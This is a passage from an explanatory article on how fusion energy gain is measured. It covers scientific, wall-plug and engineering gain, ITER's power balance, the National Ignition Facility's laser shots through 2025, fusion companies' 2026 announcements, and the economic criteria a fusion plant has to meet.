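Wurzel and Hsu estimate that the plasma in a tokamak absorbs about 90% of the heating, so scientific gain and fuel gain are nearly equal and physicists use *Q* for either. With laser targets like those at the National Ignition Facility, less than 1% of the laser energy ends up in the fuel, so a scientific gain of 1 corresponds to a fuel gain of about 110. A laser laboratory that reported fuel gain would look far ahead of a tokamak with the same scientific gain, which is why Wurzel and Hsu prefer scientific gain for judging how much plasma physics remains to be solved.

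Commonwealth Fusion Systems uses a thought experiment to defend measuring gain at the plasma alone. Suppose a plasma has a scientific gain just over 1. With a laser that is 1% efficient, each unit of light takes 100 units of electricity, and the plant is unworkable. With a perfect laser, the same plasma comes close to breaking even. The plasma performs the same way in both cases, so the problem is the laser. This is a good argument for measuring the plasma separately, provided that somebody also measures the laser's efficiency.

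### From scientific gain to electricity

Two efficiencies relate scientific gain to wall-plug and engineering gain. Heating efficiency is the share of the plant's own electricity that reaches the plasma or target as heating. Electric efficiency is the share of the output heat that turbines convert to electricity. Wurzel and Hsu use 0.4 for an ordinary steam plant, and they include in that figure the extra heat, roughly 15%, that neutrons release when they breed tritium from lithium.

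Suppose that a plant feeds back 100 megawatts of electricity to itself and that its heating efficiency is 0.7. The plasma receives 70 megawatts. At a scientific gain of 10 it releases 700 megawatts of fusion power, seven times the electricity used. In general,

wall-plug gain = heating efficiency × scientific gain

Engineering gain needs one more step. The 70 megawatts of heating do not vanish. They leave the plasma as heat along with the fusion power, so the turbines have 770 megawatts to work with, or 11 times the heating. That is where the "+ 1" comes from in

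electricity generated = electric efficiency × heating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) × electricity fed back

At an electric efficiency of 0.4 this plant generates 308 megawatts, keeps 100 and sells 208. Dividing what it sells by what it keeps gives

engineering gain = electric efficiency × heating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

which here is 2.08. An engineering gain of zero means that the plant only powers itself. A negative value means that it has to buy electricity.

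If heating is perfectly efficient and the electric efficiency is one-third, the same formula gives Lawson's rule that a useful reactor needs a gain above 2, since ⅓ × 1 × (2 + 1) − 1 = 0.

Some authors omit the final "− 1", which moves breakeven from 0 to 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems loosely describes engineering gain as the energy from fusion divided by the energy needed to run the whole plant, which is closer to wall-plug gain. Krivit gives ITER a "negative" gain of 0.66, based on 200 megawatts of electricity out for 300 in, so his breakeven is also 1. Depending on the definition, an engineering gain of 0.5 may describe a plant that sells a third of the electricity it generates or one that must buy half of what it uses.

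### Three power balances

Setting the engineering gain to zero gives the scientific gain at which a plant powers itself:

scientific gain = 1 / (electric efficiency × heating efficiency) − 1

A magnetic plant with a turbine efficiency of 0.4 and a heating efficiency of 0.7 needs a scientific gain of 1/0.28 − 1, or about 2.6, to generate as much electricity as it feeds back. If it feeds back 100 megawatts, 70 reach the plasma and fusion adds 180. The turbines then convert these 250 megawatts of heat into 100 megawatts of electricity.

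A laser plant has the same turbines, but Wurzel and Hsu expect only about a tenth of its electricity to become laser light. It breaks even at a scientific gain of 1/0.04 − 1, or 24. Of every 100 megawatts fed back, 10 reach the targets, so fusion has to supply the other 240 of the same 250 megawatts of heat. The laser plant therefore needs nine times the scientific gain to do the same job. Machines that crush a magnetised plasma with a pulse of current, as MagLIF does, may reach a heating efficiency of 0.9, which would put breakeven at about 1.8.

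The calculation for ITER uses the physicists' estimates of its power draw instead of an assumed efficiency. If the machine uses about 300 megawatts to put 50 megawatts into the plasma, its overall heating efficiency is 0.17, a quarter of the textbook value for a magnetic plant. With 500 megawatts of fusion power, its wall-plug gain is 500/300, or 1.7. Turbines at 40% efficiency would convert the 550 megawatts of fusion and heating power into 220 megawatts of electricity, 80 less than the machine uses. *ITER's net loss* (Krivit, 2023) reports the same shortfall. The engineering gain is 220/300 − 1, or about −0.27.

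The result depends on the assumed power draw. Zohm's figure of 330 megawatts gives −0.33, and the JT-60 group's figure of 200 megawatts gives +0.10. Every estimate puts ITER near breakeven and far below ten.

ITER also shows a limit of the formula, which treats heating efficiency as a constant, as if all the electricity went to heating. By Zohm's breakdown, 180 of the 330 megawatts go to magnets and general services, which need that power however well the plasma heats itself. Cowley told Krivit that in simulations ITER could get hot enough to ignite. If it did, and the operators switched the heating off while the plasma still released 500 megawatts, the scientific gain would be infinite. The turbines would make 200 megawatts and the plant would use 180, so the engineering gain would be about 0.1. Past a certain point, then, improving the plasma without raising its fusion power adds almost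 nothing to the engineering gain, and only more fusion power or a more efficient plant would raise it much.

### Why a plant needs a gain of about 20, or 100

A plant that only powers itself has no electricity to sell. Wurzel and Hsu suggest as a rule of thumb that the wall-plug gain, which is heating efficiency multiplied by scientific gain, should be at least 10. At an electric efficiency of 0.4, a wall-plug gain of 10 corresponds to an engineering gain of about 3, which means the plant feeds back a quarter of the electricity it generates and sells the rest. For magnetic plants they conservatively assume a heating efficiency of a little over 0.5, so the scientific gain should be at least about 20. For lasers, with an efficiency of 0.1, it should be at least 100.

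A plant with a lower gain has to be larger to sell the same amount of power. A magnetic plant with efficiencies of 0.7 and 0.4 and a scientific gain of 5 has an engineering gain of 0.68. To sell 500 megawatts, it has to generate about 1,240 megawatts and handle some 3,100 megawatts of heat. At a scientific gain of 20, it generates about 600 megawatts from 1,500 megawatts of heat, so it needs about half as much blanket, piping and turbine. Raising the gain to 50 cuts the heat only to about 1,340 megawatts. A gain of 20 is therefore a sensible target, since it brings most of the benefit.

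The thresholds depend on the efficiencies assumed, and the rule's assumption looks optimistic. ITER's heating systems are about 40% efficient according to the JT-60 group, and two professors whom Krivit consulted put them at a third. At 40%, with nothing else drawing power, a magnetic plant would break even at a scientific gain of about 5.3 instead of 2.6. At ITER's overall efficiency of 0.17, the rule of thumb would call for a gain of 60. ITER's engineers did not try to make it economical, and a commercial plant would leave out most of the instruments. Still, engineers have yet to demonstrate an efficiency above 0.5 for a whole magnetic plant, including refrigerators and pumps.

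Existing power stations set a higher standard. Krivit cites the Ginna nuclear plant in New York State, which has a capacity of 576 megawatts and uses 22 megawatts to run, or about 4% of its output. A fusion plant that satisfies the rule of thumb would use 25%.

### Net electricity below scientific breakeven

Under the same formula, a plant with a scientific gain below 1 can sell electricity. Wurzel and Hsu give an example with a heating efficiency of 0.9, an electric efficiency of 0.95 and a scientific gain of 0.5. If the plant feeds 100 megawatts of electricity back into heating, 90 reach the plasma. Fusion adds 45, and the plant converts 128 of the resulting 135 megawatts into electricity. After feeding 100 back, it has 28 to sell, an engineering gain of about 0.3.

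A plant can produce net electricity at a scientific gain below 1 if it recovers nearly all of its heating energy, because fusion then has to add only a little in each cycle. The heating efficiency multiplied by the efficiency of converting the output to electricity must exceed one-half. Steam turbines are too inefficient for this. At a turbine efficiency of 0.4, even perfect heating gives an engineering gain of −0.2 at scientific breakeven.

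Recovering 95% would mean turning the motion of charged particles directly into electricity, which does not work for the neutrons from deuterium–tritium fuel. Some fuels, such as deuterium with helium-3, release nearly all their energy in charged particles. But in a uniform plasma, that mixture needs a triple product of 2.2 × 10²² keV s per cubic metre for a fuel gain of 1, about 48 times what deuterium–tritium needs. A company that takes this route needs less gain but must achieve much more demanding plasma conditions.

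### The Kitty Hawk moment

Fusion researchers speak of a "Kitty Hawk moment", after the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane flights in 1903. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the name for a wall-plug gain of 1, and explicitly not for a fuel or scientific gain of 1. They chose wall-plug gain because it can be measured now, from the electricity an experiment draws and the neutrons it produces, whereas engineering gain can't be measured because no present experiment generates electricity. The comparison also fits because the Wrights' aeroplane, though useless as transport, had to lift its own engine and pilot. Wall-plug gain similarly counts all the electricity the machine draws, which scientific gain does not.

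JET's wall-plug gain was about 0.02. ITER's would be about 1.7 if it works, comfortably above a gain of 1, and its publicists could truthfully have claimed that much. SPARC's wall-plug gain is hard to predict. An MIT article of June 2017 called SPARC the first fusion device that would "make more power than it consumes", but MIT withdrew the article a day later as a mistake. When Krivit asked a project leader for SPARC's projected input and output power, the leader replied that the information was reserved for private sponsors.

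A wall-plug gain of 1 would not be enough for a power plant, because it compares the heat produced with the electricity used, and at 40% efficiency it takes 2.5 units of heat to make one of electricity. At that gain, a magnetic plant would generate 68% of the electricity it used, and a laser plant 44%. To power themselves, they would need wall-plug gains of 1.8 and 2.4 respectively.

### What engineering gain leaves out

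Engineering gain is calculated for a plant while it is running. The JT-60 group pointed out that ITER would burn for only about 7 minutes in every 30, while some of its systems draw power all the time. With the figures used above, a turbine-equipped ITER would generate about 26 megawatt-hours in each half-hour. It would use 35 megawatt-hours during the pulse and another 42 between pulses, at ITER's stated minimum draw of 110 megawatts. Over the whole cycle, its engineering gain would be about −0.67 instead of −0.27. This estimate leaves out the start of each pulse, when Jassby expects the draw to reach about 400 megawatts.

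Repairs matter more for a commercial plant. Suppose two plants have the same engineering gain, and each sells 500 megawatts when running and costs $500 million a year to finance and staff. If one runs 90% of the time, it has to sell its electricity for about $127 per megawatt-hour to cover that cost. If the other runs only 30% of the time, because it stops for long periods while robots replace parts of its wall, it has to charge about $380.

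A ratio also omits the size of the quantities it compares. An engineering gain of 3 could describe a plant that uses 10 megawatts to run itself and sells 30, or one that uses 300 and sells 900, and the second may earn its cost back while the first never does. Commonwealth Fusion Systems avoids the term "engineering gain" partly for this reason, since an owner needs to know how much electricity is left to sell. ITER writes that nobody can estimate the cost of fusion electricity until its machine has run for some years, and it does not plan to burn deuterium and tritium before 2039.

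## 2021 to 2026: a laser experiment passes breakeven

No tokamak has reached a scientific gain of 1, but a laser experiment did so in December 2022. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had a gain of about 0.01 in 2013, 0.69 in August 2021, 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025. Its triple product rose far less than its gain.

### A forecast of a thousand joules

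John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who proposed laser fusion in the 1960s, predicted that it would take about 1,000 joules of laser light. When the experiment finally worked, it took about 2 million joules. Nuckolls had worked with a pencil and a one-dimensional model, in which a pellet can only shrink evenly. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recalls the forecast in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026).

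Real pellets do not shrink evenly. At the laboratory's press panel, Annie Kritcher, the lead designer of the 2022 shot, compared the implosion to squeezing a basketball to the size of a pea with a push uniform to about 1% (Rev, *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript*, 2022). If one side moves faster than the other, some of the energy goes into lopsided motion instead of heat. Pits and voids in the capsule's diamond shell, some smaller than a bacterium, let shell material mix into the fuel, making the fuel radiate its heat away faster.

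NIF's ignition experiments began in 2011. In September 2013, a shot delivered 1.8 megajoules of laser light to a target and produced 0.014 megajoules of fusion energy. John Lindl, a Livermore physicist quoted in AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), credits the later progress to a better understanding of what spoiled the implosions and to getting more of the laser's energy to the capsule. By February 2021, the gain was 0.09.

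### August 2021

The next step was much larger because of a feedback loop. The compressed hot spot at the centre of the fuel loses heat by expanding and radiating, while helium nuclei produced by fusion heat it. If it gets slightly hotter, it fuses faster, which heats it further. For decades the hot spot lost heat faster than the nuclei supplied it. Once the heating exceeds the losses, a small improvement in the implosion can multiply the energy released.

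For the shot of 8 August 2021, the designers made the capsule 50 micrometres smaller and narrowed the laser entrance holes in the surrounding metal cylinder from 3.64 to 3.1 millimetres, so that fewer X-rays escaped. They expected about four times the previous yield and got about eight times, producing 1.3 megajoules of fusion energy from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. Kritcher attributed the difference to the capsule, which was probably the closest to perfect that the laboratory had ever had.

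The team then tried three or four times to repeat the shot but could not match it, because the design tolerated few flaws and no later capsule was as good. The designers therefore made the shell thicker, and the laser engineers supplied 8% more energy. The first shot with the new design, in September 2022, released 1.2 megajoules, less than the 2021 record. The team then adjusted the beams to make the implosion more symmetrical, and the next shot, on 5 December 2022, released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The capsule had many flaws, but the shot was the first in any fusion experiment to reach a gain above 1.

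### From 1.5 to 4.13, and the shots since

The table uses data from Wurzel and Hsu and takes some laser energies from *Igniting the future*, an article by the Polish plasma institute IFPiLM.

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 27 August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| 7 February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
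| 8 August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| 19 September 2022 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.59 |
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.89 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.26 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.55 |
| 12 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.36 |
| 18 November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.86 |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.44 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

More laser energy improved performance, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes as very sensitive to it, and NIF now exceeds its original design of 1.8 megajoules. But the two best gains came at about 2.05 megajoules rather than 2.2, after a change to the capsule. Its diamond shell contains some tungsten, which stops the most penetrating X-rays from heating the fuel too early. In older capsules the tungsten began and ended abruptly, and the shell mixed with the fuel at the boundary.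 In the new ones the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually over 6 micrometres. The first shot with the new capsule released 5.0 megajoules. The second, with a better-made target and a better-controlled laser pulse, released 8.6 megajoules.

In the December 2022 shot, about 4% of the fuel fused. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory now puts the share at almost 12%. Most of the fuel still does not fuse, so a higher gain is possible without a larger pellet. The yield rose from 5.0 to 8.6 megajoules between two nearly identical shots, which shows that individual results are hard to predict.

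NIF passed breakeven at least twice more in 2025, both times with lower yields. For a shot on 22 June, a team led by Los Alamos National Laboratory cut X-ray windows into the metal cylinder to study how the radiation affects materials outside it. The modified target still released 2.4 megajoules (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach*, 2025). A shot on 1 October exposed plutonium samples to the neutrons. It used 2.065 megajoules of laser energy and released 3.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.7, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. Neither shot aimed at a record, so the lower yields don't indicate a decline in performance.

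### Damaged optics and a larger laser

These experiments have damaged the laser. Debris from exploding targets marks the final lenses and windows, and the laser light then enlarges the marks. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report for 2025 describes a cut in the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules as precautionary. But according to the facility's director, Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, delays in funding for refurbishment left the laboratory unable to deal with the risk of excessive damage in time, and that damage has happened.

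In February 2026 the staff were halfway through refurbishing the 32 worst of the 192 beamlines. They planned to return to 2.05 megajoules in the last quarter of the fiscal year, starting in July, and to consider 2.2 megajoules in the next fiscal year. The lower limit removes most of the margin above breakeven but does not rule breakeven out, since the shot of 8 October 2023 reached a gain of 1.26 at 1.9 megajoules.

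The laboratory is preparing to upgrade the laser. On 13 April 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced that it had approved the concept for raising the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules (Critical Decision-1; NNSA 2026). Engineers will add laser glass to empty slots in the existing amplifiers. If the upgrade is funded, Brunton expects the laser to start in 2032 and to produce more than 30 megajoules a shot, a gain of about 12. He bases this forecast on an 18% increase in laser energy, so it depends heavily on the same feedback, whose effects designers have both overestimated and underestimated.

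### Which shot achieved ignition

Livermore changed how it described its August 2021 shot as its results improved. At the time, the laboratory said it was at the "threshold of fusion ignition", as R&D World reported. The laboratory's magazine now says the shot achieved "scientific ignition", but starts its count of ignition shots in December 2022.

There are two definitions behind this. The older one concerns the hot spot, where fusion has to heat the fuel strongly enough for the burn to spread into the colder fuel around it. Wurzel and Hsu use a criterion from a 2019 paper by Christopherson, Betti and Lindl:

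½ × *θ* × (energy of the helium nuclei) / (heat in the hot spot) ≥ 1.4

*θ* is the share of the helium nuclei's energy that stays in the hot spot, about 0.93 at NIF. The factor of one-half appears because only about half of the nuclei have delivered their energy by the time fusion is fastest. So over the whole burn, the helium nuclei must carry about three times as much energy as the hot spot contains. The August 2021 shot was the first to meet this condition.

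The second definition comes from a 1997 National Academies review of the US programme. It requires more fusion energy than laser energy, which is the same as scientific breakeven. The August 2021 shot fell short of this by about 30%, and the December 2022 shot was the first to meet it.

Both rules are reasonable. The hot-spot rule tests whether the plasma physics works, and the 1997 rule also counts the energy lost between the laser and the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu's estimate of that loss implies a fuel gain of roughly 75 for the August 2021 shot. The 1997 rule is harder to dispute because anyone can check it from two measured energies, whereas the hot-spot rule depends on inferences about a plasma a tenth of a millimetre across. A power plant would have to do more than meet either rule.

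In 2021, OMEGA, a smaller laser at the University of Rochester, reached a third milestone with a similar name. Its shots released more fusion energy than the heat in the hot spot, the first time this had happened in experiments where lasers strike the capsule directly. The best of those shots released 870 joules from 30,000 joules of light, a scientific gain of 0.03.

### The same triple product, 25 times the energy

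On the triple product, the August 2021 breakthrough looks like a small step backwards. Wurzel and Hsu's tables allow a direct comparison with the facility's record:

| | August 2017 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (keV) | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| Pressure (billion atmospheres) | 360 | 561 |
| Burn duration (trillionths of a second) | 154 | 89 |
| Lawson parameter (s per m³) | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
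| Triple product (keV s per m³) | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Fusion energy (MJ) | 0.053 | 1.3 |
| Scientific gain | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The triple product is half the pressure multiplied by the time. Between the two shots the pressure rose by 56%, but the time fell by 42%, so the product fell slightly.

The time fell because the second pellet was burning. A hotter pellet pushes outwards harder and flies apart sooner. Hot gas expands into empty space at a speed that grows with the square root of its temperature, so going from 4.5 to 10.9 keV should shorten the time by about a third, to roughly 100 trillionths of a second, which is close to the measured 89. Experimenters measure the time as the interval during which neutrons come out at more than half the peak rate. A pellet that ignites releases its neutrons in a shorter, more intense burst and then blows itself apart, so ignition, the goal of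 the experiments, reduces one of the three factors.

The extra energy came from two other sources. At 10.9 keV, deuterium and tritium react about 15 times as readily as at 4.5 keV. After allowing for the fall in the Lawson parameter, this suggests that a given piece of hot fuel burned about five times as completely. The remaining factor of about five in the yield probably came mostly from the burn spreading into more fuel. The triple product measures how intense the conditions in the hot spot are, but not how much fuel reaches them. It was already a poor guide to yield before any shot ignited. A shot in October 2019 had little more than half the triple product of the 2017 record shot but released the same 0.053 megajoules.

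The ignition threshold also depends on temperature. In Wurzel and Hsu's formula for a laser hot spot, ignition takes a triple product of about 2.2 × 10²² at 4.5 keV but only about 9 × 10²¹ at 10.9 keV. The 2017 shot therefore reached about three-quarters of the threshold at its temperature, and the 2021 shot reached almost twice the threshold at its own. This difference is clear from the temperature and Lawson parameter taken separately, but not from the triple product alone.

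The laser values are also much higher than the magnetic ones. The 2017 triple product was more than 20 times TFTR's tokamak record, yet TFTR's gain was five times higher. This is partly because energy is lost between the laser and the fuel, and partly because a pellet has a higher ignition threshold. Wurzel and Hsu allowed for the higher threshold in their first survey by dividing each measured burn time by three. In 2025 they used the full time and tripled the threshold instead. This moved nearly all the laser points on the chart up by a factor of three, although the pellets were no closer to ignition.

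Wurzel and Hsu concluded that beyond ignition the triple product is no longer a useful measure for laser fusion, and that it falls further in the shots with the highest gains. They ended NIF's triple-product series at August 2021 and marked that point with a gold box, although it was not a record. From there they track NIF on their new plot of scientific gain by date. They suggest that wall-plug gain could be the next measure, once machines are good enough for it to be useful.

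### 300 megajoules from the grid

NIF is a long way from needing it. At the 2022 panel, the laboratory's programme director for weapons physics said that the December shot had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Its wall-plug gain was 3.15/300, or about 0.01. If the April 2025 shot used the same amount of electricity, its wall-plug gain was 0.03, only slightly higher than the 0.02 of JET's best shot in 1997. The scientific gains of those two shots were much further apart, at 4.13 and 0.63.

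The laser turned about 0.7% of its 300 megajoules of electricity into light. Moses gives 0.5% in *The Path To Inertial Fusion Energy*, which would make the wall-plug gain even lower. At 0.7%, a shot would need a scientific gain of about 145 to reach a wall-plug gain of 1. If turbines had converted the record shot's 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy into electricity at 40% efficiency, they would have returned about 3.4 of the 300 megajoules.

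Tammy Ma, who led Livermore's work on laser fusion as an energy source, told the panel that efficiency had not been an important requirement for NIF, whose technology dates from the 1980s and 1990s. She said newer laser designs could reach about 20% efficiency. This is a fair defence, but nobody has yet driven a high-gain target with such a laser.

### Ten shots a second

Moses estimates that a laser power plant needs 10 to 20 shots a second and an electrical efficiency of about 10%. NIF fires one or two shots a day, according to Laser Focus World's *The race for laser-driven fusion energy heats up*. At ten shots a second, a plant would fire 864,000 times a day, at least 400,000 times NIF's rate.

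Estimates of the gain a plant needs vary, mainly with the laser. Popular Science's *How a US lab created energy with fusion—again* gives about 100. Wurzel and Hsu's rule of thumb gives the same figure for a laser of 10% efficiency, and about 50 for one of 20%. Slides by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory on an earlier plant design, LIFE, called for 60 with a laser of about 2 megajoules. Inertia, an American laser-fusion company, has chosen 45 for a 1.5-gigawatt plant firing ten shots a second (*Why 10 laser pulses per second (10 Hz)?*). NIF's record gain is therefore too low by a factor of 11 to 24, a much smaller gap than the one in the shot rate.

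Even if Inertia's 1.5 gigawatts refers to heat, each shot would have to release about 150 megajoules, 17 times NIF's record. If NIF repeated its record shot twice a day, it would produce an average of 200 watts. The ten shots known to have passed breakeven by October 2025 released a total of about 42 megajoules (12 kilowatt-hours) of heat. They used about 3,000 megajoules of electricity if each drew as much as the first.

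Targets are another obstacle. In 2022 a NIF capsule took seven months to make, and assembling the complete target took another two weeks. The frozen fuel layer then takes days to grow and sometimes fails. Research needs only a few good targets, but a power plant would need ten cheap, nearly flawless ones every second. It would also have to clear debris from the chamber between shots, and debris is already damaging NIF's optics at the facility's present firing rate.

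Some of this could be useful before a power plant exists. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) proposed a facility for exposing reactor materials to fusion neutrons, for which a yield of about 10 megajoules a shot could be enough. NIF's best shot has since come close to that yield, but the facility would also need about ten shots a second, far more than NIF can fire.

### A weapons laboratory's payoff

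Scientific gain is a better measure of success for NIF's owners than for an electricity company, because NIF serves weapons research. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in the 1990s and needed another way to study matter under similar conditions. At the time of the 2022 panel, about 15% of NIF's experiments were of the kind that reached breakeven. Another 15% or so tried other approaches to fusion, and the rest studied subjects such as materials at high pressure.

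For that purpose, the burst of neutrons is the product. The plutonium shot of October 2025 tested whether parts of a warhead would survive a nuclear encounter, and a stronger burst makes the test harsher. The upgrade has the same purpose. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that Brunton's projects are meant to support the laboratory's deterrence mission. For a weapons scientist who wants 30 megajoules from a single shot, it doesn't matter whether the laser drew 300 megajoules or 30.

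This also explains how the facility kept its funding from 2013 to 2021, when gains were between 0.01 and 0.09. It had other work to do, and the yield had value before it exceeded the laser energy. A programme judged only on its progress towards a power plant might not have lasted through those years.

### The numbers companies chose in 2026

Private companies mostly work on machines with far lower gains, and each can choose which number to announce. In June 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion reported that its LM26 machine had heated a magnetised plasma by compressing it. General Fusion (2026) presented this as progress towards a milestone electron temperature of 1 keV, and released the results while they awaited peer review.

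It makes sense for this company to track temperature, because an earlier compression experiment barely raised it. In that 2018 experiment, explosives compressed the plasma in 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50. According to Wurzel and Hsu's figures, the triple product rose sixfold, from 6.3 × 10¹⁵ to 3.8 × 10¹⁶, while the ions warmed only from 0.60 to 0.63 keV. Nearly all of the rise came from density and confinement time, which Wurzel and Hsu warn cannot make up for a low temperature.

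The milestone is still modest, because one keV is less than a quarter of the ideal ignition temperature of 4.3 keV and is the temperature of the electrons, while fusion depends on the ions. Temperature alone is also a weak measure of progress, as other companies' results show. In 2023 TAE Technologies heated electrons to about 1 keV in a plasma that largely confines itself with its own magnetic field, apparently a first for that type of machine, but the triple product was about a seventh of the company's 2021 result. Tokamak Energy's ST40 reached an ion temperature of 9.6 keV in 2022, over 100 million degrees, but kept its heat for only 0.012 seconds. Its triple product was 6.3 × 10¹⁸, less than a hundredth of TFTR's.

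*Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reported in August that Fuse, a company based in California, had produced 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot, which the company calls a record for a commercial fusion firm. Even if every neutron came from deuterium–tritium fusion, the shot would have released about 3.6 joules of fusion energy. NIF's best shot produced about 3 × 10¹⁸ neutrons, over two million times as many.

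A neutron count is hard to fake and easy to compare, but calculating the gain requires dividing the fusion energy by the energy the machine consumed. Without further measurements, the count is also not enough to tell whether the neutrons came from uniformly hot fuel or from a few fast nuclei, a question ZETA's team got wrong in 1957. A company that sells neutrons for testing materials would have good reason to report them, as Livermore does.

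Neither announcement relies on a triple product, so neither raises the other problem that Wurzel and Hsu described in their first survey, in which a company uses the pulse length as the energy confinement time. That problem would matter if General Fusion published a triple product. In the 2018 compression, the electrons kept their heat for 50 microseconds, and using the compression's full 139 microseconds instead would have made the result almost three times too high. The burn duration is the right time to use for a NIF pellet, because the pellet loses its heat mainly by flying apart. But a plasma that a metal wall squeezes for a hundred microseconds can lose its heat long before the squeeze ends, so a reader needs both times, along with the density and ion temperature from the same shot.

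## Why a measure can climb for decades while the payoff stays far away

On 8 October 2026 General Fusion announced that it had heated a plasma past its 1 keV target. Two days later the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory publicised a paper that headlines soon called a "shortcut to fusion energy". MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) accepts both stories as true but argues that neither puts a power plant a few years away, though headlines often imply that such results do. In February Fortune reported that Helion, an American company, had heated a plasma to 150 million degrees, and called this a milestone that could bring the first grid power in 2028. DIW (2026), a German economic research institute, complains that people have been promising fusion "in a few decades" for 70 years.

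The tokamak record for the triple product rose about 39,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, which was real progress. Such progress can still leave the payoff far away for several reasons, and the evidence from fusion supports some of them better than others.

### One condition among several

A power plant needs more than a high enough triple product. Wurzel and Hsu discuss energy gain alongside economics and social acceptance, and warn against giving any of the three too much or too little weight. Safety, maintenance and regulation affect economics and social acceptance. Only energy gain has a chart with thresholds, so it gets most of the attention.

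Exceeding one of these requirements does not make up for missing another. A plant with a scientific gain of 100 would still fail if its owners had to rebuild the inner wall every month. The same limit applies within the triple product, where extra density cannot make up for a low temperature.

Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, try to do for economics what Lawson did for energy. They start from the fact that all the energy a plant sells must first pass through a wall around the fuel. For each square metre of that wall, they add up a year's income and a year's costs:

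economic gain = income from energy / (fuel targets + wall replacement + construction and financing)

A plant must score at least 1 to survive, and its score depends on ten quantities. The plasma directly affects only one of them, the fusion power per square metre of wall, and indirectly affects the plant's overall efficiency.

In their illustrative case, electricity sells for $100 per megawatt-hour, the plant costs $10 million per square metre of wall, and its owners borrow at 2% above inflation. The wall wears out after a fixed amount of energy has passed through it, and replacing it takes about five weeks. The plant breaks even at 1.9 megawatts per square metre of wall, compared with their figure of 0.7 for ITER's design. At 3.7 megawatts per square metre, the economic gain is 1.5 and the wall lasts about ten months.

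The economic gain depends heavily on how long the wall lasts and on the interest rate. If the wall in the 3.7-megawatt plant lasts half as long, the gain falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. If instead the owners borrow at 5% above inflation, it falls to 1.2, and at 8% the plant loses money. With the heating and turbine efficiencies assumed earlier for a magnetic plant, raising the scientific gain from 20 to full ignition lifts the economic gain only from 1.3 to 1.5. The plasma also affects the economic gain through its power density. A plasma that reached only 1.9 megawatts per square metre would leave the plant at breakeven.

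Whyte and colleagues had to guess the wall's lifetime, since there is "little to no direct data" on it. They call their threshold "necessary, but insufficient" because it leaves out the cost of development and regulation and applies to a mature industry, not a first plant. According to World Nuclear News' *MIT develops framework for assessing economics of fusion* (2026), Whyte co-founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and he and Lo run a firm that advises investors. Both therefore gain if investors take fusion seriously, though their finding that plants need cheap loans does little to promote fusion.

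### Leaving the other problems until later

In 2011 Steven Cowley, then head of Britain's fusion laboratory, said that net electricity was already possible at huge cost and that the barrier was a material able to withstand the neutrons inside a tokamak (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is fusion power going to work out?*, 2011). He was too optimistic about the electricity, since JET's best shot had released about 2% as much energy as the machine drew. He was right about the material, and fifteen years later Whyte and colleagues still had almost no measurements to work from. No fusion machine has bred the tritium it burned, either.

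John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, argues in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) that the problems beyond breakeven are not much easier than breakeven itself. If he is right, a field that has nearly reached breakeven may have done only about half its work.

Putting the other problems off can still be sensible when they are expensive to test. Suppose that testing the physics costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of success. Testing a wall material also costs $10 billion, because it needs an intense source of fusion neutrons that nobody has built, and has a 50% chance of success. Starting with the physics costs 10 + 0.2 × 10 = $12 billion on average, because the wall test goes ahead only if the physics works. Starting with the wall costs 10 + 0.5 × 10 = $15 billion. If the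 wall test cost only $1 billion, starting with the wall would be cheaper, at an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = $6 billion compared with 10 + 0.2 × 1 = $10.2 billion for starting with the physics.

Fusion research on wall materials partly had to wait for the plasma physics, because the most convincing test of a wall is a machine that already produces fusion power for months. Tritium breeding depended less on the physics, since engineers can do some of that work with neutrons from fission reactors. So the delay in the physics partly caused the delay in everything else, and years of rising triple products did little to solve the other problems.

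### What a logarithmic chart hides

The usual chart of record triple products is logarithmic, so each equal step upwards is a tenfold increase. TFTR's 1995 result is 4.6 steps above T-3's from 1969, and the minimum for ignition in a uniform plasma is another 0.6 of a step above TFTR's. On the chart, tokamaks seem to have covered almost nine-tenths of the distance from T-3 to ignition, but TFTR's triple product was 27% of the ignition value.

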